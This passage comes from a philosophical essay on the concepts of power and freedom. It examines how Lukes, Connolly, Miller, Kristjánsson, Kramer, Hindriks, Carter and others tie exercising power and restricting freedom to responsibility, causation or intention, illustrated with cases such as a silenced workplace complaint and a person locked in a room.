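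He still thought the study justified the counterfactual, because people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, and similar people in East Chicago had acted on that preference thirteen years earlier. He also thought it identified the mechanism, which was US Steel's reputation together with its silence.

The comparison supports the claim about the residents fairly well, but many people in Gary depended on US Steel for work, and some might have chosen smoke over the risk of a closed plant. Lukes assumed in 1974 that pollution control need not cause unemployment. In the second edition (2005), he wrote that if Gary's steelworkers have to choose between clean air and jobs, their real interest is in having both, which would require nationwide pollution controls so that no town lost out by adopting them. This answer is sensible, but it shifts some of the responsibility from US Steel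 to Congress.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the company because the cities differed in their party organisations as well as their industry, and two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered. Crenson himself argued that party machines have little to gain from clean air, because its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. Kenneth Newton suggested in 1972 that some forms of city government may be badly suited to dealing with air pollution.

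Even if the difference in industry explains the whole delay, it shows only that a town with several steel companies acted sooner than a town with one. To hold US Steel responsible, we need to know what would have happened in Gary if the company had behaved differently, for example by announcing that it would accept an ordinance. The campaigner's remark bears on that question more directly than the comparison with East Chicago does, but it is one person's recollection, and he wished for open opposition.

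### Why power implies responsibility

Lukes needed an answer to that question about US Steel because he distinguished power from what he called structural determination. He developed the distinction by discussing a dispute between two Marxists, Nicos Poulantzas and Ralph Miliband. Poulantzas had treated people as the bearers of objective structures, and Miliband had replied that this turned those who run the state into mere functionaries of "the system". Lukes thought that if structures determined everything, there would be no place for power. Anyone who calls a process an exercise of power assumes that the people exercising it could have acted differently or, in the case of a group, that its members could have organised to do so.

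Lukes did not require that people who exercise power intend the result, or even know about it. Suppose a drug company sells a dangerous medicine without knowing that it is dangerous. If its scientists could have found out, Lukes says, the company exercises power over the people who take the medicine. But cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful, because the companies could not have known.

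Cigarettes made smokers just as ill in those years. So by "responsible" Lukes must mean more than causally responsible, although he declined to analyse the notion, which he thought was as contested as power itself. His condition is close to a common test for blame, which is whether the person could have known what he was doing.

The same test applies to the employee who deletes her complaint. Her employer does not know the draft existed, but he could easily have learned that his staff were afraid to complain, so on this view his ignorance does not excuse him. Ignorance also does not excuse the employer who never corrected the rumour about him, if he could have discovered it.

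Lukes also disagrees with Dahl about outcomes with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose B's line manager and the owner of the firm each warn her that they will dismiss her if she complains, and either warning would be enough to silence her. Given the owner's warning, the probability that she keeps quiet is 1 whether or not the manager warns her. By Dahl's formula, the manager's power over her is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the owner's power is also 0 by the same reasoning. Lukes counts both as having exercised power in what he calls the "operative" sense, and reserves "effective" for someone whose act changes the outcome.

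This result is much better than Dahl's for assigning responsibility, because under Dahl's each man could excuse himself by pointing to the other. Neither could have prevented B's silence alone, but together they could have. In 2005 Lukes allowed for such cases by writing of people who could make a difference "individually or in alliance".

### Connolly's definition

Connolly's definition is that A exercises power over B when A is responsible for something that increases the costs, risks or difficulties B faces in recognising or pursuing her interests.

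To exercise power over B, A must be *responsible* for the effect on her, and causing it is not enough. Suppose the only colleague who saw B working late takes a better job in another city. His departure makes B's complaint riskier, because nobody else can confirm her hours. But he owes her no justification for changing jobs, so he has not exercised power over her.

The definition requires only that A be responsible for *something*, so it covers omissions and standing arrangements as well as acts. For example, an employer may be responsible for having no procedure that protects people who complain. Unlike Dahl's formula, the definition does not require the employer to act, but an observer applying it needs a view of what the employer ought to have done.

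A need only increase the *costs, risks or difficulties* for B, without making anything impossible for her or even changing what she does. If B knows that she will probably lose her job and sends the complaint anyway, her employer may have no power over her in this matter by Dahl's measure, but he still does by Connolly's definition. Connolly's definition also allows an observer to divide up the losses that Harsanyi added together. A is responsible for the risk that he will dismiss B, but not for the recession that would make it hard for her to find another job.

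An increase also has to be measured against a baseline, and choosing the baseline may require a second moral judgement. Suppose an employer gives a Christmas bonus to everyone except those who complained during the year. If the bonus is part of normal pay, he has made complaining more costly. If it is a gift that he could have given to nobody, he might say that he has only rewarded the others. The payments are the same either way. An observer could ignore entitlement and compare complainers with other staff, but would then have to explain why that is the right comparison.

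Connolly includes the difficulty of *recognising* one's interests, which covers part of what Lukes called the third dimension. For example, an employer might issue payslips that show only a total, so his staff cannot tell that their overtime pay is missing. They have no grievance because they think he has paid it. This case is easier to investigate than most cases where people's wants are in question, because a researcher could give the staff itemised payslips and see how they respond.

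B's *interests* remain to be defined. Connolly suggested in a 1972 article, which Lukes quotes, that one policy is more in a person's interest than another if that person, after experiencing the results of both, would choose the results of the first for themselves. This test leaves the decision to the person concerned, but it can seldom be carried out. Nobody can spend the same ten years in two different jobs, and experiencing one may change what a person wants from the other.

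This definition correctly identifies what the colleagues disagreed about in the case of the deleted complaint, which is whether B's employer was responsible for the risk she ran. But they could all accept the definition and still disagree about that.

### Morriss's objection

Terence Ball also connected power to responsibility, writing in 1976 that to call people powerful is to assign them responsibility for outcomes that affect the interests of others. Peter Morriss quoted this in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, and argued that the connection was "essentially negative". As Lukes reports the argument, people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power. For example, an alibi shows that the accused could not have committed the crime, and someone who failed to prevent a disaster may be able to show that he could not have prevented it. Morriss added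 that we praise or blame people for what they did or failed to do, not for their powers.

If lack of power is an excuse, we must be able to find out whether someone had power before deciding whether he was responsible. Defining power in terms of responsibility seems to make this impossible. Suppose B's employer says that he is not to blame for her silence because he had no power over her. To check his excuse, we need to know whether he had power, but under this definition we would first have to decide whether he was responsible.

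The wording in *Power: A Radical View* is open to this charge. Lukes wrote that to identify an exercise of power is to assume that it was in the agent's power to act differently, so "power" appears both in what he is explaining and in the explanation. But the agent's power to act differently is an ability, or power to, while Lukes is explaining the exercise of power over someone else. We can establish that A was able to act differently, then ask whether he is responsible for the restriction on B, and only then conclude that he exercised power over her.

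The employer's excuse therefore still works if he can show that head office decides on all dismissals, and that he had no say in them and no means of protecting anyone. In that case he could not have done anything about the risk B faced, so he is not responsible for it and did not exercise power over her through it. We can establish this by finding out who signs the letters of dismissal, without first deciding whether he is to blame.

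The kind of responsibility in the definition also matters. If A need only be causally responsible, the definition is not circular, because something can be a cause without having power over anyone. But the colleague who moved to another city would then have exercised power over B, and the definition would no longer differ much from the observable-conditions accounts. If A must be morally responsible, the definition excludes the colleague. It is still not circular if we can judge A's moral responsibility from what he was able to do, what he could have known and what he owed to B.

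Morriss's objection still partly applies to the moral reading, though. Suppose a union official argues that the employer must answer for B's silence because he exercised power over her. If exercising power already includes being answerable, the official has only repeated her conclusion. She would do better to point out that he could dismiss B at will, knew his staff were afraid and could have reassured them. Those are reasons for holding him responsible, and she can state them all without mentioning power over anyone.

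The charge of circularity is more serious when the definition concerns having power. In 2005 Lukes defined powerful people as the ones we consider responsible, or could hold responsible, for outcomes that matter. If having power means being able to affect others, this definition gets the explanation backwards. We hold people responsible partly because they were able to affect the outcome, so they cannot be able to affect it because they are responsible. The definition also wrongly implies that John Stuart Mill had no power over his wife if he never used the power the law gave him, since there would be no outcome to hold him responsible for. Lukes might answer that we could hold Mill responsible if he used his power, but that is true only because Mill already had it.

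Lukes accepted Morriss's point that praise and blame attach to acts and omissions, but thought Morriss had not gone far enough. Many influences are at work in any society, and anyone who wants to know where power lies must decide which of them to look at. Lukes thought that responsibility, mainly political responsibility, guides this choice. This is a good reason for investigators to start with people whom others can call to account, but not a reason to think that being accountable is part of what their power consists in.

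Morriss also held that a society may deserve condemnation for leaving people powerless even if nobody in particular is to blame. Lukes agreed that it is a mistake to assume that the powerless must be victims of the powerful, and called this mistake "the paranoid fallacy". But he thought that calling powerlessness an injustice usually implies that somebody can remedy it. Hayward (2006) replied in *On power and responsibility* that the study of power should extend beyond agents who can be blamed.

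### What Lukes later withdrew

For the second edition, Lukes reprinted the 1974 text almost unchanged and added a list of its mistakes. He had defined power by its exercise rather than as a capacity. He had considered only effects that harm B's interests, although a person can also be powerful by advancing others' interests. He had looked only at pairs of agents, and had treated each agent's interests as a single whole, although they are usually of several kinds and often conflict. He concluded that he had defined only one kind of power, the securing of compliance with domination.

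Lukes now preferred to define power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting those of others for better or worse. Responsibility does not appear in this definition. A few pages later, however, he wrote that the power of the powerful consists in their being both "capable of and responsible for" affecting other people's interests. An employer who can dismiss his staff but has not yet affected anyone has power under the new definition, but he has it under the later statement only if "responsible" includes what he would have to answer for if he acted.

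Lukes also conceded a point about real interests. Ted Benton had objected in 1981 that even if B makes the choice, an observer must decide under what conditions her choice would reveal her real interests. In 2005 Lukes replied that there is no canonical set of real interests. Which interests count as real depends on what a researcher is trying to explain and by what method, and the researcher has to justify both. Someone studying wages in Gary and someone studying health might then reach different conclusions about whether US Steel acted against its workers' interests, without either getting a fact wrong.

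In a preface that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, he described power over others as the capacity to secure their compliance, whether or not this disadvantages them, and still attributed it only to agents whom people can hold responsible. He also acknowledged that looking for hidden power leads to "facile and unsupported claims of responsibility" and, at the extreme, to conspiracy theories. His two requirements of 1974 offer some protection against this, since an accuser must show what B would otherwise have done and how A prevented it.

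## 1983 to 2016: which obstacles someone must answer for

Anyone who applies Connolly's definition has to decide which of the risks and difficulties B faces are A's responsibility. Philosophers worked on this question mainly in a related debate about freedom, where they asked what makes an obstacle a constraint. An obstacle here is anything that removes an option for B or makes it more burdensome, and a constraint is an obstacle that counts against B's freedom. Most people's inability to run 100 metres in under ten seconds is an obstacle, but hardly anyone would say it makes them unfree to do so.

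### Behind a closed door

The political theorist David Miller approached the question in *Constraints on Freedom* (1983) through six short cases, which Brookes quotes in full in *On Freedom and Constraints* (2025). In each case, B is in a room and cannot get out because the door has closed.

In the simplest case, A knows that B is in a room, wants to confine her and pushes the door shut. In the second, A walks along the corridor and closes the door without checking whether anyone is inside. In the third, the wind shuts the door, and A, whose job is to check the rooms at seven each evening, is away on a private errand. In the fourth, the wind shuts the door and B calls out at half past six to a passer-by, who is busy, knows that checking is someone else's job and ignores her. In the fifth, A checks the room but closes the door without seeing B, who has hidden in a cupboard. In the last, the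 wind shuts the door when nobody has the job of checking and nobody is close enough to hear B.

B is equally stuck in every case. Miller's test is whether some other person is morally responsible for the obstacle, meaning that this person owes a justification for it. By this test, A makes B unfree if he confines her on purpose, closes the door without looking, or skips his round. He does not make her unfree if she hides in the cupboard, because he has done everything anyone could reasonably expect of him. The passer-by is not morally responsible either. If the wind shuts the door and nobody is near, B is unable to leave, but she does not count as unfree to leave.

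Whether B is unfree also depends on the time. If the wind shuts the door at six and A fails to come at seven as required, B is merely unable to leave for the first hour. After seven she is unfree, although nothing about the door has changed.

Felix Oppenheim, who defined power by prevention and punishment, replied to Miller in 1985. He thought that A restricts B's freedom if A's act causes the obstacle, but not if A merely fails to help her. He and Miller therefore disagree about two of the cases. For Oppenheim, A makes B unfree when he shuts the cupboard door with her inside, but not when he is away on his errand. Other writers count an obstacle as a constraint only if somebody intends it, so for them B is unfree only when A sets out to confine her.

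| What happened | Moral responsibility (Miller) | Causing it by an act (Oppenheim) | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shuts the door to confine B | unfree | unfree | unfree |
| A shuts the door without checking | unfree | unfree | not unfree |
| The wind shuts the door and A skips his round | unfree | not unfree | not unfree |
| The wind shuts the door and a passer-by ignores B | not unfree | not unfree | not unfree |
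| A checks the room while B hides, then shuts the door | not unfree | unfree | not unfree |
| The wind shuts the door and nobody is near | not unfree | not unfree | not unfree |

Where Miller and Oppenheim differ, Miller's verdicts are more convincing. B has grounds for complaint if she misses her train because A was running an errand, but not if she misses it because she was hiding in a cupboard. However, this shows only that Miller's test tracks grounds for complaint. Oppenheim could reply that he was never trying to predict those, and that a description of who closed the door should be the same whatever A's duties were.

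Miller argued that to call B unfree is to ask for a justification, and that there may be a good one. A prisoner is unfree to leave his cell even if he deserves to be there. Robert Nozick, by contrast, held that people do not restrict anyone's freedom as long as they only exercise their moral rights, so a landowner who fences off his own field leaves everybody else as free as before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justified interference still makes B unfree, and that whether she is free is a separate question from whether anyone wronged her. Miller can agree, but his test also requires a moral judgement, because an observer must know what people owe each other before he can tell whether the landowner has anything to justify.

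Miller counts an obstacle as a constraint on freedom if somebody imposed it intentionally or negligently, or has an obligation to remove it, even if weightier considerations override that obligation. He accepted that people with different moral views will therefore disagree about who is unfree. *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013) illustrates this with poverty. A libertarian who believes only in duties not to interfere will say that nobody has an obligation to give a poor person money, so her lack of it doesn't make her unfree. An egalitarian will say that she is unfree because somebody has failed in a duty to help her.

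### Kristjánsson's definition of exercising power

The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, in *Social Freedom* (1996), developed Miller's idea into what he called the "responsibility view" and extended it from freedom to power. According to Zaaiman, he defines power this way: A exercises power over B if and only if A is morally responsible for not removing an obstacle that restricts B's options. On this definition, exercising power over B always makes B unfree.

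Kristjánsson thought Miller was wrong to tie responsibility to obligations, and he set a lower standard. In his view, A is morally responsible for leaving an obstacle in place when it is appropriate to ask him why he did. Asking is appropriate when there is an objective reason to expect a normal, reasonable person in A's position to remove the obstacle. The reason need only be minimally plausible, and it counts "however easily overridable" it is.

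Kristjánsson's standard is low, as the case of the passer-by who ignored B's call shows. There is at least a minimally plausible reason to expect someone who hears a person calling from behind a closed door to open it. The passer-by might answer that he was late for work and that somebody else would come in half an hour. That is a decent answer, but by Kristjánsson's standard B was entitled to one. So he seems to be responsible for leaving her there, and therefore to have exercised power over her, though Miller thought he was not responsible.

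The expectation can also be "factual", so A may owe B an answer even if he had no duty to help. A man may have cleared the snow from a shared path every winter for ten years without being obliged to. If he stops without warning and his neighbour cannot get her wheelchair out, she can reasonably ask him why.

The definition does not depend on A's intentions or B's feelings, so A can exercise power over B through inattention, and B can be unfree without noticing it. It therefore suits the case of the employer who never corrected the rumour that he dismisses people for complaining. The rumour makes complaining riskier for his staff, and one can easily think of a reason he might have been expected to deny it. He therefore exercises power over them, although he has done nothing and would rather they spoke up.

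Kristjánsson's definition excludes plain offers because they add to B's possibilities, whereas an obstacle narrows them. If an employer offers a clerk 2,000 dollars to stay until Christmas, the clerk can still leave in November, and can now also stay and collect the money. The employer might have considerable power over the clerk by Dahl's measure, since the offer makes the clerk much more likely to stay, but exercises none by Kristjánsson's definition. Kristjánsson allowed that some offers contain an element of threat, and those count as obstacles.

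Whether an offer is plain can depend on what A should have done anyway. Ronen Shnayderman (2013), as Brookes quotes him, describes a man on a desert island who cannot climb the coconut trees and is nearly starving. A second man arrives who can climb but refuses to. Shnayderman used the case to argue that refusing to help does not make anyone unfree, because it changes neither the trees nor the first man's abilities. If the newcomer instead offers coconuts in return for a hut, and nobody could expect him to climb for nothing, he has made a plain offer and exercises no power. If people could expect him to feed a starving man, his refusal is already an obstacle, and he is using it to get a hut. The second description is surely better, but to reach it an observer must first decide what the newcomer owes a stranger.

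### How low the standard can go

Schmidt objects that "minimally plausible" is too vague to settle anything. He gives the example of a person who would be happier living in a golden castle. Happiness is a plausible kind of reason for giving people things, though here the cost easily overrides it. If such an easily overridden reason is enough, then everyone is unfree to live in a golden castle, and on Kristjánsson's definition everyone who fails to build one exercises power over everyone else. Kristjánsson would presumably say that the reason is not plausible enough, but then he needs to explain how plausible a reason must be, and Schmidt thinks Kristjánsson can only consult his intuitions about particular cases.

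Schmidt's objection leaves out an advantage of the low standard, which is that the lower the standard, the less people have to agree about before they can apply it. A libertarian and an egalitarian may never agree on whether the state is obliged to pay for a lawyer for an employee who cannot afford one. They could more easily agree that it is reasonable to ask why the state doesn't, since the libertarian thinks he has a good answer. But people who apply the low standard will find power almost everywhere, which makes it less interesting to learn that a particular employer has exercised some.

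Schmidt's own test replaces responsibility with the distribution of freedom. He equates being free to do something with being able to do it. An obstacle is then a constraint on B only if someone foreseeably makes the distribution of these abilities worse by imposing it or leaving it in place. The absence of a golden castle is not a constraint, because building one would use up resources that give many other people many options. A caretaker who forgets to unlock a room does make its occupant unfree, because he could have restored a great many of her options with almost no effort.

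The foreseeability requirement excuses people who could not have known. In another of Schmidt's examples, a boulder has rolled in front of a cave and trapped an explorer. A driver who passes in a heavy vehicle that could move the boulder, unaware that anyone is inside, does not make the explorer unfree.

Schmidt expects people to agree more readily about distributions of freedom than about justice as a whole. He suggests they would prefer a society in which one person has 1,000 freedoms and another 1,005 to one in which both have five. They surely would, but few real disputes are like that. A law against dismissing people who complain gives employees more options and employers fewer, and people who disagree about labour law will also disagree about whether the result is a better distribution. Because of such disagreement, which Schmidt admits will remain, his test deals with golden castles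 more easily than with B's complaint.

### Zimmerling's objections

Ruth Zimmerling's 2005 work criticizes Kristjánsson's account of power as well as Oppenheim's account of punishment. Zaaiman reports three objections to Kristjánsson. First, she argues that exercising power requires acting, so A cannot exercise it merely by leaving an obstacle in place. Second, she argues that Kristjánsson defines only the exercise of power and never adequately explains what it is to have it. Third, she objects that he leaves out A's intentions, since nobody can establish whether A has power without considering them.

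The objection about omissions is too sweeping. If the United States Congress sends the President a bill and adjourns within ten days, the President can prevent it from becoming law by leaving it unsigned. It would be strange to deny that he has then exercised power over the bill. An official who leaves an application at the bottom of the pile until the applicant apologises is exercising power in much the same way. Both know that the outcome depends on them and decide it by not acting.

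Zimmerling's argument about carelessness is stronger. The caretaker on his private errand has forgotten about B and has not used his position to do anything to her. She can demand an explanation and is arguably unfree until she gets out, but it sounds wrong to say that he was exercising power over her while he was at the post office. Miller's test avoids this problem because Miller asked only whether B is unfree. Kristjánsson, however, equates making B unfree with exercising power over her, although ordinary usage, which he thought a definition should respect, distinguishes the two.

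He could give up the equation and say that A exercises power over B only if A is morally responsible for the obstacle and also knows, at least roughly, that B's options depend on him. This definition would exclude the caretaker who forgot and include the official with the pile of applications. It would also exclude the employer who has never heard the rumour about himself, whom Lukes wanted to hold responsible because he could have found out. Such an employer may well be at fault, but we need not call every fault an exercise of power. Some people will still find his exclusion unacceptable.

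Zimmerling is right about having power. Kristjánsson treated exercising power as the more fundamental notion and having power as exercising it successfully, which fails in the case of Mill and his wife. We can easily repair his account by saying that A has power over B if he can impose an obstacle on her, or leave one in place, for which he would then be answerable. But this repair reverses Kristjánsson's order by making the ability more fundamental than its exercise.

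Treating power as an ability also answers most of the objection about intention. Nobody can succeed at something he was not trying to do, so if having power means exercising it successfully, an observer needs to know what A intended, and Kristjánsson's account provides no way to find out. If having power is an ability, the observer can find out who holds the key, who signs the letters of dismissal and what the law allows without knowing what A wants. For example, a caretaker with the only key to a building has power over the people in it even when he intends nothing.

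### Any human cause

Kristjánsson's approach is one of three main ways to decide which obstacles are constraints. The wider of the other two counts every obstacle that another person's action helped to cause. Its best-known defender is Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). On his account, B is unfree to do something if she would be able to do it but for other people's actions or what they are disposed to do. It doesn't matter whether those people meant any harm or could have known.

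Causes of this kind can lie very far back. Miller imagined someone who throws away an apple seed. Years later the seed has grown into a tree, which sets off a rockfall that traps a person in a cave. He thought it ludicrous to say that whoever threw away the seed made that person unfree. Kramer accepts that conclusion. Schmidt adds a wet leaf that falls from a tree, glances off a street lamp and lands under the foot of a man, who slips on it and breaks his ankle. He could have played tennis if the lamp had not been put up, so by this test the people who put it up made him unfree to play. Oppenheim tried to avoid such results by giving less weight to longer chains of causes.

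Kramer accepts them because he thinks a theory of freedom should first establish who is unfree and only then ask whether anyone must justify that unfreedom. If the moral question comes first, people who disagree about justice cannot agree on the facts they are arguing about. Brookes finds this persuasive. He observes that each new version of the moral test has added conditions, such as reasonableness or being open to praise and blame, to deal with cases that the previous version got wrong.

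This kind of clarity helps in measuring freedom, but not in defining power. The person who threw away the apple seed did not exercise power over someone in a cave decades later, and the man who took out his wallet did not exercise power over the thief. Someone could accept everything Kramer writes about unfreedom and still need a further condition to define power over others.

Kramer's test also leaves out omissions. If they counted, he argues, almost every inability would become unfreedom. If pooling enough of the world's resources could send people to Mars, everyone on earth would be unfree to go there, because the rest of humanity has not paid for it. But leaving out omissions has equally odd results. Schmidt describes a boy in a cave beside a busy street, where a small rock blocks his way out. People walking past can see and hear him, and they know that any of them could release him by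 taking one step to the right, onto a button that works a machine. None of them does, and he stays there for weeks. No human action put the rock there, so by Kramer's test the boy is merely unable to leave.

Peter Morriss mocked the distinction between unfreedom and mere inability with a story, recounted by Brookes, about a farmer who finds a man trapped behind a boulder. The farmer asks how it happened, and the man asks why that matters. The farmer explains that he has been reading Kramer and is strongly opposed to unfreedom but not to mere inability, and he leaves the man there. Morriss asked why anyone should care so much more about unfreedom than about inability. His own answer was that both injure people, but unfreedom also insults them.

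### Intention and the indifferent dictator

If an insult distinguishes unfreedom, then unfreedom may seem to require someone who intended the insult. Isaiah Berlin wrote of "deliberate interference" by other people and quoted Rousseau's remark that ill will maddens us and the nature of things does not. Berlin did not always require intention, but others have done so consistently. The philosopher J. P. Day compared two employers who each lock a secretary in the office overnight. The first forgets that she is working late, and the next morning is mortified and offers to make it up to her. The second does it to punish her for slacking. She forgives the first and threatens to report the second, and Day concluded that only the second had violated her liberty.

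Her reaction is weak evidence for this. A secretary who has spent a night on the office floor because her employer forgot her might well be furious, and if the employer who punished her had apologised sincerely, she might have forgiven him too. Miller compared two laws that keep people in a country. One is meant to stop them from leaving, and the other requires them to repay the cost of their training, which they can do only by staying. He thought people might resent incompetent legislators who had not foreseen the second law's effect more than misguided ones who acted on sincere convictions.

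Kramer's counterexample is harder to answer. A man locks a room to confine one person, not knowing that someone else is inside too. If only intended obstacles count, the first prisoner is unfree to leave and the second is not, although the same man locked them both behind the same door. It is hard to believe that only one of them is unfree. A defender of intention could reply that only the first has been insulted, but that explains only why the first has the greater grievance.

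Keith Dowding and the philosopher Martin van Hees nevertheless defended intention in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (2007), and again in 2008 after Ian Carter and Kramer had replied. According to Hindriks's *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator* (2016), part of their case rests on another observation of Berlin's, that it would be strange if a person could become freer just by changing what she wants. A prisoner who comes to like his cell is still confined to it. Dowding and van Hees argue that this is a reason to define freedom in terms of intentional constraints, but Hindriks rejects the argument.

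Berlin's observation alone does not favour any of the three tests. It counts against a definition on which B is unfree only if somebody stops her from doing what she wants. But an observer can find out whether someone caused an obstacle, intended it or owes a justification for it without asking what B wants. To reach a conclusion about intention, Dowding and van Hees need a further premise about how other people's behaviour would change if B wanted something else.

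Hindriks, who defends the test of moral responsibility, starts from the same thought about insult as Berlin. He agrees that people who restrict others on purpose show ill will and therefore a lack of respect, but argues that people who restrict others out of indifference show a lack of respect too. The dictator of his title need not intend to oppress anyone. Such a ruler might close the only road out of a valley to build himself a hunting lodge, knowing that the villagers will no longer be able to reach their market and not caring. He doesn't intend to confine them and would have done the same if the valley had been empty, so by the test of intention they are as free as before.

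That is hard to accept, and Hindriks gives a good reason. A tyrant who confines the villagers out of malice at least takes them into account. The indifferent tyrant acts as if they were not there, so he shows them no respect, if respecting people means giving weight to how they will be affected. Schmidt describes a case with the same structure, in which a man shoots down an airliner because he enjoys seeing it light up the sky. He regrets that the passengers will be hurt but accepts it, and they survive with serious disabilities. He did not intend to disable them, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that he has not restricted their freedom.

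The argument from respect supports Hindriks in counting more than intended obstacles, but perhaps not every obstacle for which someone is morally responsible. People are also responsible for honest slips, and a conscientious caretaker who forgets one room in twenty years has shown its occupant neither ill will nor indifference. A judge who sends a guilty man to prison does not show him a lack of respect either, although Miller would call the man unfree. Hindriks could reply that respect also includes being ready to account to people for what one has done to them. The caretaker and the judge both owe such an account, and refusing it would be disrespectful. This reply would explain why responsible people must answer to B, but Hindriks would still need a standard such as Miller's or Kristjánsson's to explain what makes them responsible.

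The three tests can give different results for the same obstacle within a week. On Monday a technician at B's firm installs a new mail filter and tests it properly. That night the labour inspectorate changes its email address, and the filter treats the new one as junk, which nobody could have foreseen. On Tuesday B writes to the inspectorate about her overtime, and the filter deletes her message. On Wednesday she works out what has happened and tells the manager, who says he has more important things to deal with. On Friday the technician offers to fix the filter, but the manager now wants to stop further complaints from getting out and tells him to leave it.

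B's position is the same from Tuesday onwards, since whatever she sends to the inspectorate disappears. She is unfree from Tuesday by Kramer's test, because she could have got her message through if the technician had not installed the filter. She is unfree from Wednesday by the test of moral responsibility, because the manager then knew of the fault and could have had it corrected just by asking. She is unfree only from Friday by the test of intention. Hindriks's point about indifference applies to Wednesday and Thursday, when the manager did not want to silence her and did not care that the filter was doing it.

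The manager exercised power over B from Wednesday on Kristjánsson's definition, but presumably only from Friday on Zimmerling's, since that was when the manager first did something about the filter. Wednesday seems better, because by then the manager knew that B's complaint depended on him and left it there, as a President does with an unsigned bill. An inspector who wants to know how many complaints went missing should still count from Tuesday.

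## 2001 to 2013: whether threats and deterrence count as power

A can keep B's complaint from reaching the labour inspectorate by using a mail filter to delete it or by threatening her so that she never writes it. On one view of freedom, only the filter makes B unfree, and on one view of power, only the threat is an exercise of power. Anyone who accepts both views seems bound to conclude that A never makes B unfree by exercising power over her, although the usual objection to power is that it makes people unfree.

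Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, accepts both views but denies that the conclusion follows. One is Kramer's view that B is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible, which its defenders call pure negative freedom. The other is the view of power that the Italian political scientist Stoppino set out in a book whose third edition appeared in 2001, and later in *A formal classification of power* (2007).

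### Power that works through B's will

For Stoppino, A exercises power over B when A changes B's conduct in A's own interests and that conduct remains at least minimally voluntary. If B would have stayed in a room, but decides to leave because A points a gun at her and tells her to go, he has exercised power over her. If he pushes her out, he has used violence, because her leaving does not depend on her decision.

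Carter places violence in a wider category, preclusion, which covers every case where A makes an act impossible for B. Suppose the Australian government fences off the whole outback. A resident of Milan can no longer go there, whether or not he was planning a trip. The government hasn't touched him, so this isn't violence, but it isn't power either, because his staying out doesn't depend on his will. The mail filter is also preclusion.

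Bachrach and Baratz had drawn a similar line when they said that a sentry who shoots a saboteur uses force and not power. Weber's definition would count pushing B out of a room as power, since the person pushing carries out his will despite her resistance, and many people would agree. Excluding force from power is partly a choice of words, but it is useful because a government that has to drag every taxpayer to the bank lacks something that a government has when people pay because it tells them to.

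Stoppino then sorts forms of power by what A acts on, whether A hides what he is doing, and whether A intends the result or merely benefits from it.

| What A acts on | Hidden | Open and intended | Open and merely in A's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's available alternatives | – | coercion, remuneration | anticipated reactions |
| B's factual knowledge and values | informational manipulation | persuasion | imitation |
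| B's unconscious processes | psychological manipulation | – | – |
| B's social surroundings | situational manipulation | conditioning | merely interested conditioning |

Coercion here means threatening a penalty, and remuneration means promising a reward. The last row covers indirect power. For example, parents who cannot influence a rebellious son might persuade one of his friends to do it. This is situational manipulation if they hide the arrangement from him and conditioning if they don't.

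A can exercise these forms of power by means of violence, economic resources or symbols. An employer who threatens to dismiss B and one who promises her a bonus both use economic resources, but the first coerces her and the second remunerates her. Carter thinks other typologies have confused forms with means by contrasting "coercive" with "economic" power, since people can use economic resources to coerce others.

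B's deleted complaint is an example of anticipated reactions. Her employer didn't intend her to delete it and didn't know it existed, but her silence saved him the overtime pay. By this definition, he exercised power over her even though he did nothing that afternoon.

The employer who never corrected a false rumour about himself is harder to classify. His staff's silence saves him money, but he would rather they spoke up. In Carter's account, power is useful to A because it brings B's conduct into line with A's preferences. If "interests" means preferences, this employer has exercised no power, but if it means whatever benefits him, he may have exercised a good deal. The classification therefore has to specify which meaning it uses.

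### Why a threat seems to leave B free

Carter illustrates pure negative freedom with a garden wall. If a neighbour builds it three metres high and B cannot climb it, she is unfree to enter his garden. If it is two metres high and she could climb it with huge effort, she is free to enter. She is also free to enter if the neighbour will open a door in the wall in return for her next three years' salary, or if he leaves the door open but credibly threatens to kill her if she uses it.

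Most people are reluctant to accept the last of these. Hobbes accepted it because he thought that only external obstacles to movement take away liberty, and fear is not one. The philosopher Hillel Steiner took the same view. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) quotes his conclusion in *Individual Liberty* (Steiner, 1975) that neither making a threat nor making an offer diminishes anyone's liberty.

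Steiner argues that threats and offers work in the same way, by reversing B's preference between two options. Carter gives the example of a driver looking for somewhere to park. One person threatens to fine her 10 dollars if she uses a certain space. Another offers her 10,000 dollars to leave it empty. Both make not parking there the more attractive option, but the offer does so far more effectively. If the threat made her unfree to park there, the offer would too, and if anything more so. Hardly anyone who thinks of freedom as the absence of interference would say that the offer makes her unfree, so it seems that the threat doesn't either.

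The argument shows that a threat cannot restrict B's freedom just by changing what she prefers to do, but threats and offers can still differ in other ways. The driver who parks after the threat will be 10 dollars poorer than if nobody had spoken to her, while the driver who parks after the offer will have what she had before.

Distinguishing being free to act from acting freely resolves part of the puzzle. B is free to refuse a bandit who says "Your money or your life", since nothing makes refusal impossible. But if she hands over the money out of fear, she doesn't do so freely. Oppenheim held that people act unfreely when they act from fear of a sanction. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti held that they act unfreely when they act because they have no acceptable alternative. Power can therefore make B act unfreely while leaving her free to do otherwise.

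Carter applies the distinction to Joseph Goebbels's sarcastic remark that people in Nazi Germany were free to write what they liked provided they weren't afraid of the concentration camp. Up to the moment of arrest, those who were afraid were as free to write as those who were not, but those who kept silent out of fear did so unfreely.

People who live under a government like Goebbels's have less freedom to act, besides acting less freely. If a defender of pure negative freedom could say only that they act less freely, the theory would be too favourable to Goebbels. Garnett makes this point about slavery. An enslaved person may spend most of the day obeying threats, and a theory that still called that person substantially free would be mistaken.

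### Freedom as a count of combinations

Carter's solution is to distinguish a specific freedom, such as the freedom to leave this room in ten minutes, from overall freedom, which is how free a person is in total. Two people can have the same specific freedoms and differ greatly in overall freedom. A man may be free to shoot a policeman on any one day this week but not on three days in a row, because after the first shooting he would be in jail.

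So overall freedom must depend on which acts a person can combine, and also on probability. Someone whom others are 99 per cent certain to stop is much less free than someone whom they are 1 per cent certain to stop. For each combination of acts, we therefore ask how likely it is that someone would prevent B from carrying it out if she tried. Adding up the answers gives what Carter calls her expected preclusion:

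expected preclusion = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

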